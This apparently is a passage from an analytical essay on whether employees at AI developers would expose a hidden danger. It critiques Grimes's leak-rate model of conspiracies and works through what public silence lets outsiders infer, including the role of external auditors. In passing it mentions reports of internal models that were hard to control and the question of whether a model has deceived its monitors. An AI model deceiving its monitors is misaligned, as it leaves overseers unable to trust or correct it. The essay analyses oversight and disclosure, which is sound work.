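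For comparison, 0.6 percent of US federal employees who witnessed wrongdoing in 2010 told the news media. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 50 witnesses would tell the media is 26 percent. But few of those federal employees had seen a danger to public health or safety, and people may well be more willing to disclose something that could kill people.

### Leak rates from exposed secrets

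Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from real secrets. He wanted to find out whether huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. He wrote the chance that a secret has leaked after t years as

L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is each person's chance of leaking in a year, by accident or on purpose, and φ is the expected number of leaks a year from the whole group. Grimes assumed that by the time each secret came out, the chance of a leak had reached at least 50 percent. If the secret lasted t years, φ is then at least 0.69 ÷ t, and dividing this minimum by the number of people gives a minimum for p.

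| Secret | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Minimum leaks per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Even at the PRISM rate, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people at NASA would almost certainly have come out within four years. This use of the method is sound because the argument requires only a minimum rate.

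At the same rates, a leak from a group of 50 people at an AI developer is unlikely. The chance that one of them leaks in a given year is 0.02 percent at the PRISM rate and 1.2 percent at the FBI rate. Grimes's results imply that about 250 people could keep a secret for 50 years with only a 5 percent chance of exposure.

The first problem is the head count of 30,000, which is the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom presumably knew nothing about PRISM. Grimes chose this figure to make p as low as possible. If only 300 people knew, p would be a hundred times higher, and a group of 50 would have a 2 percent chance of leaking each year. In effect, the only solid fact in each case is how long the secret lasted, and the rest depends on a guess at the number of insiders.

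There is also an error in the other direction, because all three secrets came out. Suppose 100 agencies each have a secret that 500 people know, and ten of the secrets leak within six years. Someone who studied only a secret that leaked in the sixth year would assume a 50 percent chance of exposure by then, instead of the true 10 percent, and would overestimate the yearly leak rate more than sixfold. Grimes concedes that exposed cases may bias p upward, but replies that his high head counts more than make up for this and that even small conspiracies such as Watergate came out quickly. Watergate is another exposed case, though, so it can't correct the bias.

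Grimes also treats p as fixed and assumes that people leak independently, though he accepts that p varies with how invested people are in the secret. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses a more useful idea from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if people who reveal it lose little and gain a lot. On this view, a secret at OpenAI became easier to reveal in 2024, even though the same people knew it, because the company stopped making former employees choose between criticizing it and keeping their equity.

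The FBI case also shows that a leak rate can reveal little about whether employees stayed silent. The chemist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about the faulty tests between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. The model counts those years as successful secrecy, even though he was reporting the problem throughout.

Another flaw in Grimes's original formula is that the chance that a secret has come out can fall as insiders die, which is impossible because exposure can't be undone. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, fixes this by adding up the risk over time.

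### What silence tells outsiders

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer is hiding a particular serious danger, and a 60 percent chance that such a danger would have surfaced by now. Nothing has surfaced. Out of 1,000 such developers, 200 would have the danger, and at 80 of those it would not have surfaced. If there are no false alarms, nothing would have surfaced at the other 800 either. The danger is therefore present at 80 of the 880 developers where nothing has surfaced, or about 9 percent.

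How reassuring the silence is depends mostly on the 60 percent.

| Chance that a real danger would have surfaced | Estimated chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|
| 6% | 19% |
| 39% | 13% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 90% | 2% |

The top row uses the share of all frauds that employees probably expose. If that rate transferred to AI developers and no one else could reveal the danger, silence would lower the estimate by only one percentage point. Knowing that employees often expose fraud would then provide almost no reassurance.

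False alarms affect what outsiders can infer from a warning more than what they can infer from silence. If a tenth of the 800 safe developers also produced a public warning, the estimated chance of danger at a silent developer would rise from 9 to 10 percent. But only 120 of the 200 warnings would be true, so the estimated chance of danger after a warning would fall from 100 to 60 percent.

Waiting longer may not help much either. If all 50 insiders have a 2 percent chance of disclosing each year, the estimate falls from 20 percent to 8 percent after one silent year and 3 percent after two. If half of companies silence everyone and staff in the rest have a 4 percent chance, the estimate falls to 12 percent after one year and 11 percent after two. It then stays there, because nearly all the developers still hiding the danger are ones where nobody will ever speak.

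The calculation also needs a clear definition of when a danger signal has surfaced. In 2026, employees of AI developers resigned in public, signed letters and told a journalist that some internal models had been hard to control. But an outsider can learn little about whether a particular model has deceived its monitors from such general warnings, so for that question the lack of a specific report still counts as silence.

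Dangers can also surface through independent reviewers who check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that staff sometimes tell such reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Telling a reviewer is a much smaller step than calling a journalist. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

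If employees have a 39 percent chance of revealing a danger, and auditors independently have a 30 percent chance, the combined chance is about 57 percent. Silence from both would then lower a 20 percent estimate that a danger exists to about 10 percent, compared with 13 percent if only employees could have revealed it. This assumes that auditors publish what they find, which a confidentiality agreement could prevent. The two chances may also fall together. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of reviewers, and two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had worked on an outside investigation.
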